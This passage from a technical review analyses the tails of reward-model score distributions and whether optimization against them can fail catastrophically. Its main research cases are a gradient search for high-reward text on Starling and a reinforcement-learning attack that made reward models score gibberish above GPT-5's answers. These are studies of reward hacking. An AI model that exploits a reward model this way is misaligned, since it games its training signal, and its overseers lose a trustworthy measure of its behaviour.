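| Starling, random tokens | one peak, slight right skew | heavier than normal | fits a light or a heavy tail, with one outlier | near 0.20 over part of the range, fluctuating elsewhere |
| Starling, Llama's text | left skew | roughly straight | bends down | does not level off |

Kwa and colleagues interpret the first and third samples as approximately normal and therefore light-tailed. They call the second ambiguous because the outlier could indicate a heavy tail, but the Hill plot is consistent with a light one. They give more weight to the third sample because Llama is a more reasonable base policy than a random token generator, and they conclude that Starling is more likely to be light-tailed where the theorems apply. They did not score any model-written text with the Pythia reward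 model.

### What the plots can distinguish

On random text, the Hill plot cannot show whether the tail is heavy or light. A power law with α = 5 produces a value of 0.20, but exponential data produce almost the same value at the top 1%. The authors are right that the plot is consistent with a light tail, but it is equally consistent with a heavy one. They apply a different standard to the other sample, where they say that a Hill plot should level off if the tail is heavy. By that standard, a plateau near 0.20 on random text would count in favor of a heavy tail.

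A wider plateau in the Hill plot is stronger evidence against an exponential tail. For 30,000 exponential values, the expected Hill estimate is 0.15 at k = 100, 0.20 at k = 500, 0.24 at k = 1,000 and 0.32 at k = 3,000. It stays between 0.19 and 0.21 only from about k = 365 to k = 595. A plot that stayed flat from k = 300 to k = 3,000 would be hard to reconcile with exponential data, but a plateau a few hundred values of k wide would not. The estimate also depends on the rewards' arbitrary zero point, which adds more doubt. Even normally distributed rewards give 0.20 at the top 1% if their mean is 0.9 standard deviations below zero.

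The outlier in the exponential plot is also weak evidence, because in one of every 20 exponential samples the largest value exceeds the second-largest by more than three times the sample mean.

Zhou points out that the study includes no generalized Pareto fit and no check of how the estimates change with the threshold, either of which could have helped. Even the smaller sample, Llama's text, has 160 exceedances at the top 1%, enough for a test of ξ = 0 to detect a power law with α = 5 about 77% of the time.

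Showing that Starling's tail is heavier on random text than on Llama's text would be harder. By Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ with 80% power takes about 1,570 exceedances in each sample, and detecting a difference of 0.20 takes about 390. The two Starling samples have 1,500 and 800 exceedances above the 95% quantile.

The evidence on Llama's text is better, mainly because of the exponential plot. That plot bends down wherever zero is set, so the rewards become rare faster than exponentially over the range of the sample. The Hill plot adds little, because a power law's plot can also fail to level off when zero is in the wrong place. The authors claim only that the Hill plot provides no evidence of a heavy tail.

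The range covered by 16,000 sequences is enough to describe what best-of-N would select for N up to perhaps a few hundred, but not what a KL-penalized policy could reach.

### Random tokens and base-policy text

The failure theorem concerns text generated by the base policy. Uniformly random tokens are the right sample only if the base policy itself picks tokens uniformly at random. Otherwise, sampling them measures how common high scores are among all possible strings, nearly all of which are gibberish that a chat model would almost never generate. Random strings and chat model outputs hardly overlap, so rewards can have a light tail on one and a heavy tail on the other.

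Starling's results show the difference. Its scores have a slight right skew on random text and a left skew on Llama's text, although the reward model is the same. (The sequences also differ in length, so the type of text may not be the only cause.)

Gibberish still matters because training can push a policy toward text that the base policy would hardly ever write. But uniform sampling is unlikely to find the kinds of gibberish that matter. Llama's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so only about 3% of random 1,024-token sequences contain the same token twice in a row, and about one in a million contains it three times in a row. A string that repeats "the" a hundred times, like those Pythia learned to write in the planted-error experiment, would almost certainly never appear. Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for high-scoring sequences, which the next section covers.

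Random text may also make scores look more normal. If the score is a sum of small contributions from 1,024 independent tokens, its distribution will be close to normal in the middle of its range. This could explain why the plot for the Pythia reward model, the only evidence about that model, is nearly straight. The tokens in real answers are not independent, so the same averaging may not happen.

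Llama's text is much closer to what the theorems require, but it does not consist of answers to users. Reward models learn from answers to prompts, whereas each of these sequences continues five random tokens. Because each sequence has its own random opening, the sample describes an average over openings and could entirely miss a particular prompt for which the reward model makes extreme errors.

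### From a light-tailed reward to a light-tailed error

Even a perfect measurement of U would leave the question of X. Kwa and colleagues call a light-tailed reward "a strong indication that error is light-tailed". This is correct if error and true utility are independent, and the proof is short. If U has a light upper tail, the average of e^(sU) is finite for some s > 0. Since U = V + X, independence lets us split this average into a product:

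E[e^(sU)] = E[e^(sV)] · E[e^(sX)].

Both factors are positive, so the product can be finite only if both factors are finite. Markov's inequality then gives

Pr(X > x) ≤ e^(−sx) · E[e^(sX)],

which is an exponential bound on the error's tail.

A similar argument works over a finite range and needs no assumption about the limit. Let m be the median of V. If X > x and V ≥ m, then U > x + m. The events X > x and V ≥ m are independent, and the second has probability at least 1/2, so

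Pr(X > x) ≤ 2 · Pr(U > x + m).

If one reward in 10,000 exceeds some level, at most one error in 5,000 exceeds that level minus m. Under independence, a sample of rewards is therefore nearly as informative about large positive errors as a sample of the errors themselves.

Without independence, the rewards may provide no information about the error. Suppose that rewards follow a standard normal distribution and equal true utility for nearly all answers, but half of the answers that score above 3 contain a disaster, such as a fatal dose recommended in fluent prose. Each disaster lowers true utility by an amount D, drawn from a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and mean 1,000. For these answers V = U − D, so X = D, and the error is heavy-tailed. The rewards are still exactly normal, so sampling more of them would not reveal the heavy tail.

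In this example, about one answer in 1,500 is a disaster, which lowers the base policy's average utility by 0.7 units. The highest of 1,000 rewards exceeds 3 about 74% of the time, so disasters lower the average utility of best-of-1,000 by about 370 units. Every plot in the study would still show a typical light tail.

Kwa and colleagues consider such cancellation unusual and do not expect it in practice. It does sound like a coincidence, because a huge error has to cancel an equally huge loss of utility. But the cancellation is automatic whenever a reward model fails to notice how bad an answer is, since X is defined as U − V. If V is below −2x and U is above −x, then X must exceed x. Therefore

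Pr(X > x) ≥ Pr(V < −2x) − Pr(U ≤ −x).

If disastrous answers give true utility V a heavy lower tail and the reward has a light lower tail, the error must have a heavy upper tail. So the authors' expectation amounts to assuming that V has no heavy lower tail.

Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on what V means. If V is human approval on the Bradley-Terry scale, a score 20 points below a normal answer already means that practically everyone would reject the text, so there is little reason for V to take values around −1,000. If V measures consequences, such as money lost, the assumption is much harder to defend. The paper gives financial returns as an example of a heavy-tailed true reward. It also says that real errors probably depend on utility, so its inference cannot rest on the proof that assumes independence.

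Kwa and his coauthors caution that their result may not extend to other reward models. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowers true utility. Kwa and his coauthors' main explanation is that error and utility are dependent, but they allow that OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors even if the open ones do not, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open ones.

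Zhang and colleagues cite the study in their introduction as an example of heavy-tailed reward-model scores, although it found no clear case of heavy tails. But in their experimental section, they write that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

### Score distributions from newer reward models

Researchers have since looked at the scores of many newer reward models, usually for purposes other than measuring the tail. The standard benchmarks are of little help for that. *RewardBench* counts how often the preferred answer scores higher, and *RewardBench 2* (2025) mostly counts how often the correct answer scores highest out of four. Stretching the scores without reordering them can turn a light tail into a heavy one, but it changes neither count. *RewardBench 2* also uses the gaps between scores for questions with several correct answers, and it stresses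 the importance of examining score distributions as well as accuracy.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) uses exhaustive search instead of sampling. The researchers wrote a prompt that calls for a very short answer and scored every possible one-token response with ten open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. This gives each model's exact highest score among one-token responses.

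An exhaustive search counts every token equally, so it has the same problem as random text. For one-token answers, weighting each score by the probability a language model assigns to that token would fix this. It would give the exact reward distribution with that model as the base policy, including its rarest answers. There are too many long answers to score them all this way.

Several other studies sampled many full answers to the same prompt, which is closer to what best-of-N does. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) used the reward model TÜLU3-8B-RM to score 1,024 answers to each of nine school math problems. The scores formed two clusters, which the researchers fitted with a mixture of two normal distributions, and they saw the same pattern with two other reward models. They suspect that Bradley-Terry training separates good answers from bad ones, and that each cluster is normal because a neural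 network adds up billions of random variables. The second explanation is a weak argument about tails because those variables are not independent and the central limit theorem mainly describes the middle of a distribution. The tail data are also sparse, since only about ten of the 1,024 answers to each problem lie in the top 1%.

*BEACON* (2025), a method for deciding when to stop sampling answers, uses a normal distribution as a working assumption for the bulk of the scores from a Nemotron reward model. Some prompts also produced a few unusually low scores, and the method is designed to limit their influence. This makes sense for finding the best answer, but it does not measure the upper tail.

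*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used larger samples, with 8,192 answers per prompt from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The researchers picked four prompts without looking at the rewards and compared the scores with a normal distribution. They concluded that the scores need not be normal, which does not determine the type of tail.

The closest thing to a later tail fit is in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, by Li, Qian and Mou (2026). They wanted to use a small sample to predict the best reward among many answers. They had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct complete each of two partial answers to a competition math problem 5,000 times, scored the results with Skywork-Reward-V2, and fitted a truncated normal distribution to the top 20% of the scores for each. R² was 0.9957 and 0.9989 for the two partial answers, compared with 0.9851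 and 0.9707 for normal distributions fitted to all the scores. Histograms for nine more partial answers looked similar.

Those R² values are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two smooth tails give a high R² on a quantile plot. Comparing the top 20% of an exponential distribution with the top 20% of a normal one gives about 0.98. The plots of log density are more convincing because they curve downward like a parabola, whereas an exponential tail would give a straight line. For this reward model and these problems, the density of scores seems to fall faster than exponentially within the sample. Li and colleagues also assume that the normal shape continues indefinitely, as their error bound for larger N requires, but only about five scores per sample lie in the top 0.1%.

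The largest dataset comes from Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They used six open reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a language model with a math or coding problem. For one language model's answers to a set of math problems, they fitted several families of distributions separately to the scores of correct and wrong answers, then checked each fit with an Anderson–Darling test. They concluded that distributions from extreme value theory describe the scores reasonably well.

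That conclusion overstates the evidence. For the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Qwen3, the best family passed the test on 62% of problems for correct answers and 41% for wrong ones. The reported likelihoods also imply that a typical fit used only about 200 to 300 answers, which leaves two or three in the top 1%. The fits are to whole distributions, so they provide little information about the tail.

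Their comparison of correct and wrong answers is more useful. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger variance. If both groups are normal, the wrong answers eventually dominate the highest scores, even though every tail involved is light. Yano and colleagues estimate that this happens when N is around

exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and c and w stand for correct and wrong.

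For example, suppose rewards are normally distributed, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for wrong answers. The formula gives an N of about 3,000, but it relies on an approximation that overstates the largest of N normal values. The two tail functions cross at a reward of 6, which about one answer in 32,000 exceeds in either group. A sample of 30,000 would contain about one such answer, so a tail fit would mostly describe the range where high scores still indicate correct answers.

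None of these studies fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the highest scores or checked whether the result was stable as the threshold moved. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates a tail parameter for each prompt, but it first rescales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and it uses "heavy" to mean that many answers score close to the maximum. No generalized Pareto fit to the unbounded scores of an open reward model seems to have been published. The data for such a fit already exist, with 10,000 answers per problem. A threshold at the 95% quantile would leave 500 exceedances, the minimum Zhou requires by default, and the standard error for each problem would be about 0.045 if ξ is near zero.

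## Searching for rare high-reward text

The largest of n sampled rewards usually lies near the level that one answer in n exceeds, so reaching rewards that are ten times rarer takes ten times as many samples. Optimization avoids this by repeatedly changing a text and keeping the changes that raise the reward model's score, so it can reach text that the base policy would not produce in any sample of realistic size. However, this gives only the text's score, and the theorems also depend on how likely the base policy is to produce such text.

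### The search on Starling

Kwa and colleagues ran a search of this kind on Starling, using a faster version of a method for finding text that defeats a chatbot's safety training. The method uses the gradient of the score to predict which token replacements will raise it. The search ran for 1,000 iterations on sequences of 133 tokens.

The best sequence had a reward of 2.2377, compared with an average of −0.3329 for text from the base policy, Llama 2 7B-chat. Its log-probability under that policy was −1,339.70, a probability of about 10^−582. This averages 10.07 nats per token, or about 1 in 24,000 for a typical token. Choosing tokens uniformly at random from Llama's vocabulary would give each one a probability of 1 in 32,000, so the base policy is only slightly more likely, per token, to produce this sequence than random choice is.

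Kwa and his coauthors then consider a policy that writes this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. The formula for making a rare event common gives a KL divergence of

0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1339.70) = 13.35 nats,

and the average reward rises by

0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.0257.

(The paper prints a wrong sign in each calculation, but its results are correct.)

Simple selection raises the average reward far more at the same KL divergence. Keeping only the top fraction p of answers gives a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats, so 13.35 nats corresponds to keeping the best one in 628,000. If rewards are normally distributed, that raises the average by about 4.9 standard deviations. The found sequence would raise it more only if the standard deviation were below about 0.005. Mroueh's upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-N reaches 13.35 nats at an N of about 1.7 million,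 and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives tighter bounds for cases where single answers have a substantial probability.

The sequence is therefore useless to a policy that is penalized for KL divergence. Using it to raise the average reward by one unit would take about 520 nats, whereas the same increase takes about one nat with an exponential tail of rate 1. For the increase to take only 0.1 nats, a sequence this improbable would need a reward of about 13,000.

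### How much the failed search shows

Kwa and his coauthors conclude that Starling does not show the pattern in their failure theorem, because the rewards they found were small and the log-probabilities were extremely negative. Their conclusion is correct for the sequence they found, but it is weak evidence about the tail.

The reward of 2.2377 is only a lower bound on the maximum, as the paper acknowledges. The search did not cover the whole space, so the paper "cannot rule out" a tail heavy enough for catastrophic Goodhart. There are about 10^599 sequences of 133 tokens from Llama's vocabulary, far fewer than the 10^2000 the paper cites but still too many to search exhaustively.

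The probability of 10^−582 is also a very loose lower bound. The KL divergence required depends on the tail function, which is the total probability of all texts with a reward that high. If one in 10^30 of the possible sequences scored as well as the one found, and each was just as likely, their combined probability would be about 2 × 10^−13. A policy could then produce one of them 1% of the time with a KL divergence of about 0.24 nats instead of 13.35. Ordinary text may also score that high. If Llama's rewards were normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, one answer in seven million would exceed 2.2377, and a policy could produce such answers 1% of the time with a KL divergence of 0.11 nats.

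The search also maximized reward without favoring likely text. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that optimizers can find cases too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others because they search the wrong kind of input or get stuck. The Starling sequence looks like an example of the first problem. A search that penalized improbable text would be a more direct test, because the danger depends on how much reward a policy gains per nat.

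A successful search would have been much more informative than this failed one, because a single sequence with a huge reward and a moderate probability would prove that a KL penalty is too weak, regardless of the rest of the distribution.

### Gibberish that beats good answers

A stronger search on newer reward models did find very high scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to raise a reward model's score, but converted the language model's tokens into different ones before scoring, which took the search outside natural language. They mainly attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on *RewardBench 2*, and repeated the attack on a related model based on Qwen3. The table gives average rewards on 100 test prompts, with eight attack responses per prompt, and the share of responses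 that beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama-based: reward | Llama-based: beats GPT-5 | Qwen-based: reward | Qwen-based: beats GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Attack, tokens read with another model's vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

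The winning texts are repeated fragments of code and many languages, with no recognizable answer. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the 26.3-point gap between this gibberish and GPT-5's answer means odds of about 260 billion to 1 that a person would prefer the gibberish. Practically nobody would, so nearly all of the gap is error.

Sampling would not have suggested this. Among the random sequences, the highest of eight rewards averaged −2.33 and the lowest −4.16, which suggests a per-prompt standard deviation of about 0.64. The stronger attack's average reward is more than 70 standard deviations above the random average.

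Even so, these scores are not evidence of a heavy tail. There are more than 10^10,000 possible sequences of 2,048 tokens, the length used in the attack. The largest of that many independent draws from a normal distribution would lie about 220 standard deviations above the mean. A normal reward distribution over random text would therefore also include strings that score this high. Drawing any conclusion about the tail requires knowing how common such strings are.

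The attack also shows that a search limited to short sequences can miss high-reward text. When Zhang, Huo and colleagues truncated the weaker attack's responses, every version of up to 1,792 tokens scored below GPT-5's average. The reward then jumped from about 7 to above 30 between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens. A search over 133-token sequences could not have found these texts. The attack was trained only on the scores of complete responses, however, so such a search might have found shorter texts with high rewards.

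They used no KL penalty. Under a penalty of weight β, the optimal policy would write a set of texts with base probability q, all scoring r points above everything else, more than half the time once

q · e^(r/β) > 1.

For r = 26.3, the set needs a base probability of only about 4 × 10^−12 at β = 1 and about 10^−114 at β = 0.1. For the Starling sequence, β would have to be below about 0.002. Whether the gibberish would still appear under a penalty therefore depends on its base probability, which the attack does not measure.

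### The attack under a penalty

Zhang, Li and colleagues, a different team that stretched reward scores in the earlier experiment, repeated the attack on the same Llama-based reward model, this time with penalties. They used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, responses of up to 512 tokens and β = 1. They scored the decoded text with a separate OpenAssistant reward model as a stand-in for true utility.

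Under a KL penalty, the target reward kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the stand-in score rose and then fell. The sample average of e^(sU) grew faster with s than it would for a normal distribution. Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4 reduced this growth, with order 4 reducing it more, and the stand-in score rose toward a plateau.

The paper describes this as heavy-tailed reward behavior arising from the attack. But the rewards were measured on policies during training, and the failure theorem concerns the base policy. A policy that has learned an exploit for some of its answers produces a mixture of low and high scores, which can look like a heavy tail. For example, suppose 90% of rewards equal −1/3 and 10% equal 3, which gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of e^U is then 2.65, compared with 1.65 for a standard normal, although no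 reward exceeds 3. The experiment is better evidence that a KL penalty of this strength did not stop the attack, though even that depends on an older reward model's scores for very odd text.

### Reweighted sampling

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by sampling from a different model, called the proposal, that produces the event more often. It then corrects for the difference. If p is the base policy, g the proposal and h(y) equals 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is

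(1/k) · Σ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ)/g(yᵢ).

Its average is exactly the true probability, provided that g can produce every relevant text that p can.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate how often chat models give harmful answers to a particular request. They made each model less safe by adding a vector to its internal activations. They then brought this version closer to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities and by switching to the original model after the first few tokens. They chose the settings using a small set of requests, then used the resulting proposal to generate answers to all the requests. A judge model marked each answer as harmful or not.

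On 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 samples mostly agreed with the results of 10,000 ordinary samples. The reported overall efficiency gain was 10 to 20 times. The method could estimate probabilities of about 10^−4 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one answer that rare.

The check is weak at low probabilities. One harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible with any true probability from about 3 × 10^−6 to 6 × 10^−4. The comparison also left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. Angell and colleagues report much smaller estimates too, including one of 5 × 10^−12, which ordinary sampling cannot confirm.

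Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, in fairly general settings, importance sampling needs about e^D samples, where D is the KL divergence from the ideal proposal to the actual one. The ideal proposal here is the base policy restricted to the rare event. If the actual proposal is the base policy itself, then D = log(1/q), where q is the event's probability under that policy, and the method needs about 1/q samples, the same as ordinary sampling.

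Too small a sample usually gives too low an estimate. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the exact bounds for rare events. If log(p/g) varies little within the event, an estimate from a sample about 400 times too small reaches half the true probability at most 5% of the time. Requiring that the proposal can produce every relevant text does not keep p/g small. Mixing token probabilities half and half meets this requirement, but p/g can still reach 2^133 (about 10^40) for a text of 133 tokens.

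To apply this to a reward model, an analyst would replace the harmfulness judge with the condition U > t and repeat the estimate at several values of t. This would produce a log-survival plot that extends well beyond the sampled range. The reward model determines whether U exceeds t, so judge errors would not affect the measurement. The analyst would need the probability of each text under both models, which generally requires access to the base policy's weights.

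A policy trained against the reward with a KL penalty is a natural proposal, because the optimal such policy has p/g proportional to e^(−U/β). In an ideal case, the reward is standard normal and the proposal is the optimal policy at β = 1/6. Then 1,000 samples would estimate Pr(U > 6), which is about 10^−9, to within about 8%. Ordinary sampling would need about 150 billion samples for the same accuracy.

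Real training is unlikely to produce that policy. If the trained policy mostly produces one kind of high-scoring text and almost never another, the second kind will be missing from the sample and the estimate will probably be too low. Several proposals trained in different ways would help detect this, but they could all miss the same texts.

Large overestimates are easier to rule out. The estimate is never negative and its average equals the true probability, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times that probability at most 5% of the time. A high estimate is therefore good evidence that high rewards are common enough to be dangerous, but a poor proposal can produce a low estimate even when they are.

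*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which has similar limits. The method moves from one text to another so that extreme texts appear more often by a known factor. The experiments use a numerical readability score, so they are closer to reward measurement than work on harmful answers is. The averages converge in the long run from any starting text, but a chain of limited length may never reach some kinds of text.

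Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with extrapolation from a model's internal activations. Importance sampling was more accurate on the small models and randomly drawn inputs they studied. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which covers probabilities from 10^−9 to 10^−5, explains that the extrapolation can be biased when the activations are not normally distributed, because it splits each activation vector into two parts and recombines parts from different samples as if they were independent. Recombining parts would add little for a typical reward model, because the score depends on only one direction in the final activations and changing the others leaves it the same.

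### Extrapolating from the largest values

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the largest observed values instead of changing what they sample. For each of m requests they measure the probability p that the model produces a particular harmful output, then convert it to a score

ψ = −log(−log p),

which has no upper limit. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the fraction of requests that exceed each one:

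log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Setting S = 1/n gives the score expected for the worst of n requests, −(log n + b)/a. This is a log-survival plot extended by hand, and it assumes that ψ has an exponential tail. That assumption is narrower than the Gumbel class, which the paper gives as the basis for the method. The paper justifies the choice partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models.

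The tests used between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a normal distribution fitted to all the scores. The new method underestimated the value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit. In a smaller experiment that measured p by repeated sampling, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and none of the tests extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude.

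For rewards, an analyst can fit the line to U directly, without taking logarithms. This doesn't help decide whether the tail is heavy, because a straight line already assumes that it is exponential. Suppose the analyst has 30,000 rewards and wants the level that one answer in a billion exceeds. The table shows what an exponential tail predicts if it starts at the level that one answer in 3,000 exceeds and has the correct average excess above it.

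| True distribution | Predicted level | True level |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| Pareto, α = 5 | 20.7 | 63.1 |

The prediction is too high for the normal distribution and a third of the correct value for the power law. With ten observations, the average excess has a relative standard error of about 32%, and an error of that size would move the exponential prediction by about 4 in either direction.

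The method extrapolates over prompts, while the tail in the theorems is usually over answers. As Jones and colleagues designed it, the method would take the probability of a very high reward for each of many prompts and predict the highest such probability in a larger set of prompts. This could be useful because prompts differ greatly. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewording could change the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 × 10^−12 to 1.5 × 10^−3. They also used estimates for 30% of their reworded prompts to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. Because scores are not comparable across prompts, the analyst would first have to choose a reward threshold for each prompt, for example relative to its median score.

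## Tail estimates on bounded scores

Many scores used in place of human judgment lie between 0 and 1. Classifiers and answer checkers usually output a probability, and researchers often rescale rewards to that range before comparing methods. A score with an upper limit cannot have a heavy tail, yet estimates of ξ on such scores range from about −1 to above +1, depending on the scale and the threshold.

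### One ranking, three tail indices

A classifier typically computes an unbounded number L, the log-odds, and converts it to a probability S = 1/(1 + e^(−L)). The odds, S/(1 − S), equal e^L. Ranking answers by L, S or the odds gives the same order, so best-of-N picks the same answer with any of them.

Their tail indices differ. Suppose that L has an exponential tail, so that Pr(L > x) = C·e^(−λx) for large x. Then

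Pr(e^L > y) = Pr(L > log y) = C·y^(−λ),

which is a power law with α = λ. For the probability, the gap 1 − S is about e^(−L) when S is close to 1, so

Pr(1 − S < u) ≈ C·u^λ.

| Scale | Upper tail | ξ | ξ if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | exponential | 0 | 0 |
| Odds | power law | 1/λ | 1 |
| Probability | ends at 1 | −1/λ | −1 |

A sample may not reach far enough to show these limits, so it helps to know the local ξ, the value that best matches the tail at a given point. It equals the slope of the reciprocal of the hazard rate. If L has hazard rate h at some point, then S has hazard rate h/(s(1 − s)) at the corresponding score s, and differentiating the reciprocal gives

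ξ_S = ξ_L + (1 − 2s)/h.

If the log-odds L are exponential with λ = 1, the local shape parameter of the score's tail is 0.98 at a score of 0.01, zero at 0.5 and −0.98 at 0.99. The tail of a probability can therefore look like a power law at a moderate threshold and like a hard limit at a high one, even though the log-odds are exponential throughout.

### A pre-registered test on toxicity scores

Zhou encountered both effects in a study of toxic text. Four open language models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo) each continued 30,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard dataset for eliciting toxic output. The classifier Detoxify then estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic. Although Detoxify is not a reward model, any learned score between 0 and 1 poses the same statistical problem.

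Zhou tested whether ξ adds anything to simpler statistics, that is, whether two models with the same average toxicity, and the same average among their worst tenth of outputs, can still have tails of different shapes. Zhou pre-registered the test, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before the main run. A pair of models had to meet five conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | What it guards against |
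|---|---|---|
| Equal means | 95% interval for the difference lies within ±0.10 | mistaking a shift of the whole distribution for a change in the tail |
| Equal averages in the worst tenth | 95% interval for the difference lies within ±0.20 | mistaking a larger tail for a differently shaped one |
| Sample size | at least 500 exceedances per model | noise |
| Fit | Anderson–Darling test gives p > 0.05 for both models | using ξ where the generalized Pareto law fails |
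| Threshold stability | ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentage points either way | picking a lucky threshold |

The tolerances for the first two conditions are in log-odds. A shift of 0.10 would raise a toxicity probability of 0.003 to about 0.0033. These conditions require positive evidence that the models are similar, because failing to find a difference might only mean that the sample is small. A pair that met all five conditions then had to have estimates of ξ more than 0.10 apart, with non-overlapping 95% intervals.

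### How many exceedances a comparison needs

The sample-size rule comes from Smith's large-sample variance for a generalized Pareto fit, (1 + ξ)²/k. The difference between two independent estimates has twice that variance. For a two-sided test at the 5% level to succeed 80% of the time, the true difference Δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, so

k ≥ 2 · 2.80² · (1 + ξ)² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 · (1 + ξ)² / Δ².

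| Difference in ξ | Exceedances per model | Prompts per model, threshold at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

These numbers assume that ξ is near zero. If ξ is near 0.9, as it seemed to be for the raw probabilities, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 5,700 exceedances. The minimum of 500 is well below what the formula requires, and even when ξ is near zero it gives 80% power only for differences of about 0.18 or more.

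Zhou tested the two final criteria on artificial data. One sample in each pair came from a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 0 and the other from one with a known ξ of 0 or larger, with 80 pairs for each combination of difference in ξ and sample size. With no true difference, at most 4% of pairs passed. With a true difference of 0.15, 79% passed at 1,000 exceedances and 90% at 1,500. With a true difference of exactly 0.10, the pass rate levelled off near 46% however large the sample, because about half of all estimates fall below the required 0.10. The formula therefore gives a minimum, and Zhou advises planning for true differences about 1.5 times the smallest one worth reporting.

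This check covers only the final criteria. The artificial data could not test the other conditions because it had no bulk to compare, fitted the model by construction, and had no range of thresholds.

### A large difference from 100 exceedances

The first false positive came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition. Zhou added random noise to Qwen's input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, to see whether this changed the tail. The estimate of ξ was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with noise a quarter the size of a typical embedding. The fit passed the Anderson–Darling test in all four noise conditions, with p-values from 0.61 to 0.86. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates for the same two conditions were 0.907 and 0.916, and the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

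The pilot fails the sample-size condition because a threshold at the 95% quantile leaves only 100 exceedances. Its confidence intervals were already wide, running from 0.24 to 1.00 without noise and from 0.65 to 1.33 with it. At ξ = 0.9 and 100 exceedances, the standard error is 0.19, so sampling error alone would typically separate the highest and lowest of four estimates of the same value by about 0.39. The four pilot estimates differed by less than that. The accepted fits do not show that the model holds, because a test on 100 points rejects only severe departures from it.

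### Heavy tails that vanish on the log-odds scale

The second false positive persisted in the larger sample. The table gives the estimates for raw probabilities and for log-odds, each with the p-value of the fit test.

| Model | ξ, probabilities, top 5% | p | ξ, log-odds, top 1% | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.080 | −0.004 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | 0.020 | −0.055 | 0.27 |
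| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.004 | −0.099 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | 0.002 | −0.179 | 0.25 |

Taken literally, the left-hand estimates describe extremely heavy tails. Mistral-Nemo's would imply an infinite average, which is impossible for a score that never exceeds 1. Three of the four estimates fail the fit test, but Qwen's estimate of 0.91 passes, so a study of Qwen alone could have reported a heavy tail.

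The two halves of the table use different thresholds, so the change of scale does not explain the whole difference between them. Mistral-Nemo allows a direct comparison because both of its estimates use the same outputs, the top 1% (about 300). The estimate is −1.01 on the probability scale and −0.18 on the log-odds scale.

Zhou explains the value near −1 with a proposition about scores that pile up at their maximum. Among Mistral-Nemo's top 1%, 14% scored above 0.9 and 9% above 0.95. As the threshold approaches the maximum, the piled-up scores make up a growing share of the exceedances, and the likelihood favors the distribution with the shortest possible range, the uniform distribution (ξ = −1). Below −1, the generalized Pareto density becomes infinite at its upper limit and the likelihood has no maximum, so an estimate of −1.01 is better treated as a failed fit than as a measurement.

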